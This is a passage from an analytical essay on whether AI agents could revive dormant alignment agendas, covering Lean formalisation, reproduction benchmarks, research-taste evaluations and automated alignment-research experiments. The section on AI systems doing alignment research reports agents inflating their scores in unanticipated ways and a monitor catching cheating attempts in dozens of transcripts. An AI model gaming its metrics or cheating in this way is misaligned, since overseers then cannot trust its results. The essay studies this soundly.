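This is a useful result, but the definition behind it is narrower than Collins's. Let *R₀* be the paper alone, and let *R₃* add the code of related papers and the results of running it all. Li and colleagues define a paper's tacit knowledge as

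*the decisions that an agent cannot settle from R₀ but can settle from R₃*

Under this definition, knowledge is therefore tacit only if the agent can recover it from the larger record. The agent can learn how a community usually prepares its data, because that habit is visible in code, but it cannot learn why the community rejects a certain kind of explanation if nobody recorded the rejections.

Researchers can record such verdicts if someone gives them cases to judge. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had a model write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced researchers to score them. Four people scored each set alone, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was 53% before the discussions and 68% afterwards for the scores in which they were strongly confident. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would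 work, while others arose because somebody had misread the proposal. A group about to close should therefore record verdicts after a discussion, along with the reasons.

A similar record exists for conceptual work. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,461 arguments against positions in decision theory, philosophy and AI risk, nearly all rated by one researcher, Emery Cooper, using a detailed rubric. Given the rubric and three rated arguments about a position, a model can rate a fourth fairly accurately. This is probably the closest anyone has come to storing a conceptual researcher's judgment in a form that others can use, although it covers only how to judge arguments, not how to choose what to work on.

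### The enormous theorem

The best test of turning informal results into checked ones comes from pure mathematics, in the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups, which are the building blocks of all finite groups. About 100 mathematicians wrote the proof, which fills roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles.

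Mathematicians announced in 1983 that the proof was complete, but a gap remained until 2004, when another 1,221 pages filled it. By then the people who understood the proof were ageing, and in 2015 Scientific American described the fear that it would be lost when they died. Four of the experts had published a 350-page overview in 2011, and *Rewriting the enormous theorem* (Thomas, 2015) reported that a group of mathematicians was partway through rewriting the whole proof by hand.

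In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a proof of the Enormous Theorem written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. A month earlier, Claude had written a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026).

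Nobody now has to trust a retired expert's memory to know that the classification is true. The project also corrected errors in the written record. Most were minor, but 34 needed a deliberate fix. The worst was in a 1986 argument for one step, the Unbalanced Group Theorem. 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that a key claim in this argument was false and that Axiom repaired the proof with a new theorem. Axiom worked on the repair with Ronald Solomon and Richard Lyons, who co-wrote the 2011 overview, and built on a theory that Solomon had published in 1976.

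The experts were still alive to help, so the project does not show how well agents would have managed without them. But the flaw had been in print for 40 years, so the experts' knowledge had not kept the proof correct.

The code does not replace the experts' understanding. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take more than four years, and the reader would still not learn why the original mathematicians chose this approach or which of their methods might solve another problem. Models may be able to explain some of this to a student, but a proof checker cannot confirm that the explanation is right.

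### Why agent foundations is harder to formalise

Researchers in agent foundations have not agreed on what an agent is, as Altair acknowledged in *Agent foundations*, whereas everyone who worked on the classification of finite simple groups agreed on what a finite simple group was. AI agents could probably formalise logical induction quickly, since its definitions and proof are in print, but that would preserve the part of the agenda that was already least likely to be lost.

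Gaps in the record are also easier to find in group theory than in alignment research. 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes a separate project at Tsinghua University, where an AI system formalised four of the theorems behind the classification in about seven months. The system often found that an author had left out a condition stated earlier or had assumed that readers would see that two definitions were equivalent. It can detect a missing condition and pass doubtful cases to a person because the formal proof fails without that condition, whereas no proof fails when a definition of agency does not capture the intended concept.

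The Tsinghua system also records failed routes so that it does not try them again. Theorists could use this feature while practitioners are still available. Agents could prove what follows from several rival definitions and show practitioners the strangest consequences. Recording which ones the practitioners rejected, and why, would preserve some of the problem framing that published proofs leave out.

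### Rebuilding experiments from papers

For empirical agendas, the test is whether an agent can reproduce a published result from the artefacts alone. OpenAI's *PaperBench* (April 2025) asked agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and graded 8,316 parts of the work separately. According to The Decoder, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest, at 21%.

Newer benchmarks set different tasks, so their scores do not continue the same series.

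| Benchmark | What the agents had | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| PaperBench, April 2025 | Machine-learning papers without their code | 21%, counting partial credit |
| RECLAIM, September 2026 | Papers with code, data and trained weights | 41% of papers reproduced |
| RECLAIM | Papers without trained weights | 27% reproduced |
| RECLAIM | Papers without code | 15% reproduced |
| PaperBenchX, October 2026 | Papers mostly from other sciences, with specialist software | 14% of tasks fully reproduced; 59% counting partial credit |

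*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 papers from the NeurIPS 2025 conference. Results depended heavily on what the original researchers had released. In a larger sample from the conference, a third of the papers came with everything, 44% lacked model weights and 13% lacked code. Weighted by those shares, the strongest agent's success rate is about 30%.

These figures understate what AI can do, because the benchmark did not include the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Agents have also effectively solved CORE-Bench, an older benchmark in which they only have to rerun released code. The kinds of failure are more informative than the rates. Failed attempts on the newer benchmark used on average only 29% of the computing time allowed, so most agents stopped long before they had to. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking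 any part of it against the paper's numbers. An experienced researcher knows to check early, and a developer could put that advice in the agent's instructions.

*PAPERBENCHX* (2026) tested frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Its graders delete the results an agent reports, rerun the agent's program from scratch and score only what that run produces. Agents often built and ran much of an experiment but failed to show that it supported the paper's claim. On 71 of the 93 tasks, no agent achieved a full reproduction. Most of these tasks involved specialist software for fields such as antenna design and chemistry, which alignment researchers do not need, so the results are only an indirect guide to how well agents could reproduce alignment papers.

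The effort needed to work from artefacts alone (*Cₐ*) is therefore falling for empirical agendas, most of all where the researchers released everything. If an agenda's code and weights survive, getting it running again may soon take little human effort.

### Judging ideas before anyone tests them

A group that can rerun old experiments still has to decide which new ones are worth doing. Language models' ability to judge this varies widely with the task.

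Language models are improving fastest at designing experiments on problems that someone else has chosen. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures this skill by the computing time a model's experiments use. A researcher who matches an expert's score with half the expert's computing time has twice the expert's taste. By this measure, the taste of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that rate continued, it would increase sixteenfold in a year. The estimate comes from eight tasks, and the true doubling time could plausibly be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

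Models do worse when they have to compare proposals without running anything. Baig and colleagues tested models on 92 pairs of safety proposals on which researchers agreed fairly well. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, while another researcher would choose it an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, 60% is hard to distinguish from guessing.

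Predicting which experiments will work is also difficult. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave six recent models seven new papers on language processing and asked them to propose small follow-up experiments. The models ranked their proposals and stated the probability that each experiment would pass a threshold they had set. Other AI agents then ran almost all of the 415 proposed experiments.

Kanke scored the forecasts by the average of

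*(stated probability − outcome)²*

where the outcome is 1 if the experiment passed and 0 if it did not, so lower scores are better. The models scored 0.192. Giving every experiment the pass rate seen on the other papers would have scored 0.240, so the models did know something about what would happen. Their rankings were less useful. A model's first choice was the experiment that the judges valued most in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but simply taking whichever experiment the model had written down first did about as well. The judges were also language models, and no human researchers took the test for comparison.

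*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals by AI agents with the papers that researchers in the same areas later published. The agents fell well short of the human communities, and were better at finding the directions a community would take than at turning those directions into the specific approaches it would use. But even a model that predicted a community's choices perfectly would do little to help revive a shelved agenda, because the community has already chosen to work on something else.

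The measures of conceptual judgment are more encouraging. The best model in August 2026 scored 73.6 on the index built by Cooper and colleagues, and the highest achievable score is probably about 91. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 correctly answered 98% of the index's multiple-choice questions about decision theory, a subject close to agent foundations. But someone had already made those questions precise enough to have right answers, and doing that is much of what agent foundations researchers find difficult.

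### AI systems that do alignment research

AI systems already carry out some alignment research with little human help. In April 2026, Anthropic reported an experiment on training a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher, which imitates people supervising an AI more capable than themselves. The measure of success was

*performance gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (student's full ability − teacher)*

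Two human researchers spent a week on this and recovered 0.23 of the gap. Nine copies of Claude, which shared a forum and could test their ideas automatically, then recovered 0.97. According to Anthropic, this took 800 hours of the agents' research time and cost about $18,000.

The Decoder reported that the improvement disappeared when Anthropic tried the method on a production model. The agents had also raised their scores in ways the researchers had not anticipated. In its technical report, Anthropic concluded that the main difficulty in alignment research is shifting from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success.

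The next study dealt with this problem better. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had Claude look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery. This time they checked the methods on tests that Claude had not seen and on larger models, and the gains held. On deception, Claude closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with an average of 20% for six experienced safety researchers. The researchers had at most eight hours and could not revise their methods after seeing results, whereas Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run, so Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison.

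A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, so anyone using agents to revive an agenda would need a way to detect cheating. The agents also mostly refined methods that were already popular in the literature, and 98% of their proposals on flattery used one published technique. Such agents could take up a dormant agenda whose methods are in print, but they might never try a method that its originators kept private.

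Every task in these studies had a score. Agents can make rapid progress on a shelved post-training method if someone supplies a good test of it, but there is no comparable evidence for agendas whose main problem is finding the right test.

### Nesov's case for unfinished research

If AI systems will soon do most alignment research, it may seem pointless for people to work on anything that needs decades to pay off. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues the opposite. His argument runs as follows:

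1. People will be able to hand research directions over to capable AI systems when these arrive.
2. How well people can direct the systems, and how wisely they choose the directions, depends on how well they already understand them.
3. Partial progress therefore keeps its value even if people could never have finished the work in time.
4. Without it, people would have to rely more heavily on the AI's own judgment about what to pursue.

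Nesov thinks this applies particularly to agent foundations and decision theory, because interpretability is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

One commenter accepted that a half-finished paper is better than nothing but guessed that short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because the same hours could go to urgent work. A flawed theory could also mislead the AI systems. Another commenter pointed out that somebody has to decide to give an agenda computing power, so one that AI companies' leaders do not respect may never get any. Others replied that outside researchers can use publicly available models, though this works only while companies keep selling access to models good enough to do the research.

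The argument supports documenting agendas more than keeping a group employed. As in the earlier insurance example, a permanent group is worth much less when a timely revival is likely to succeed. If AI systems can complete a well-described agenda, a funder should pay for the description and can worry less about what the researchers who wrote it do next. This holds only if the description gives the AI enough to work from.

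Practitioners doubted this in a March 2026 discussion, *What's the state of using current AIs for agent foundations research*. One researcher reported that a colleague, David, tried to hand work to language models at least once a day. The models were good at finding known facts and could sometimes combine a few of them into a proof that was technically dense but conceptually simple. They were almost always useless on anything new, producing relevant-sounding words that did not make sense together.

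A participant who had barely tested Claude Fable and OpenAI's Sol, and had seen no significant difference, later asked whether they had changed this. The reply was that the "jury's still out", although both models were better at what earlier ones already did fairly well. Both now have successors.

The doubt about proofs is out of date, because formalising the classification took far more than combining a few known facts and produced a new theorem. The doubt about new concepts remains, because nobody has reported a model finding a definition or problem framing that agent foundations researchers adopted.

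### Who would check the revived work

A model trained on an agenda's papers and posts might learn the community's wording without its standards. It could then write convincing essays that no practitioner would have accepted. The results on safety proposals give this worry some support, since models seemed to give too much weight to how well a proposal answered the assigned question.

Human newcomers, like language models, often learn an agenda's vocabulary before they can judge its ideas. A funder can test for this problem. Before an agenda closes, its practitioners could grade a set of definitions or explanations, including some that are attractive but wrong, and keep half the grades private. Years later, someone could check whether a model's grades match the private ones. A model that passed might still misjudge a new kind of mistake, but people could at least reject one that failed.

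There may also be nobody left who can judge what the AI produces. People without specialist knowledge can check an experiment by rerunning the program from scratch, as the PaperBenchX graders do, to see whether the claimed result appears, and they can check a theorem with a proof checker. The best way to judge which questions matter is probably to keep a few former practitioners on call. They could review the AI's work for a few days a year, which would take much less of their time than doing the research. They would not be perfect judges, since even the safety researchers who discussed their verdicts often disagreed.

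The last objection is that better AI tools could make practitioners harder to replace, because experienced people gain the most from them, as employers told MATS Research about senior engineers. Under the measures defined earlier, better tools can raise the tacit share while reducing the absolute loss. Suppose reviving an agenda takes a newcomer 9 researcher-years from artefacts alone and 3 with practitioners to help. If AI cuts these times to 6 and 1, the tacit share rises from 0.67 to 0.83, which is consistent with the objection. But the absolute loss, which is the extra time the funder would have to support if the practitioners were gone, falls from 6 researcher-years to 5.

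The loss could also grow. If AI cut the first figure only from 9 to 8, the loss would rise to 7, because the tools would mostly help people who already had a practitioner to guide them. This is most likely for an agenda with slow feedback and a sparse record, because newcomers would have trouble telling which of the AI's many results to trust.
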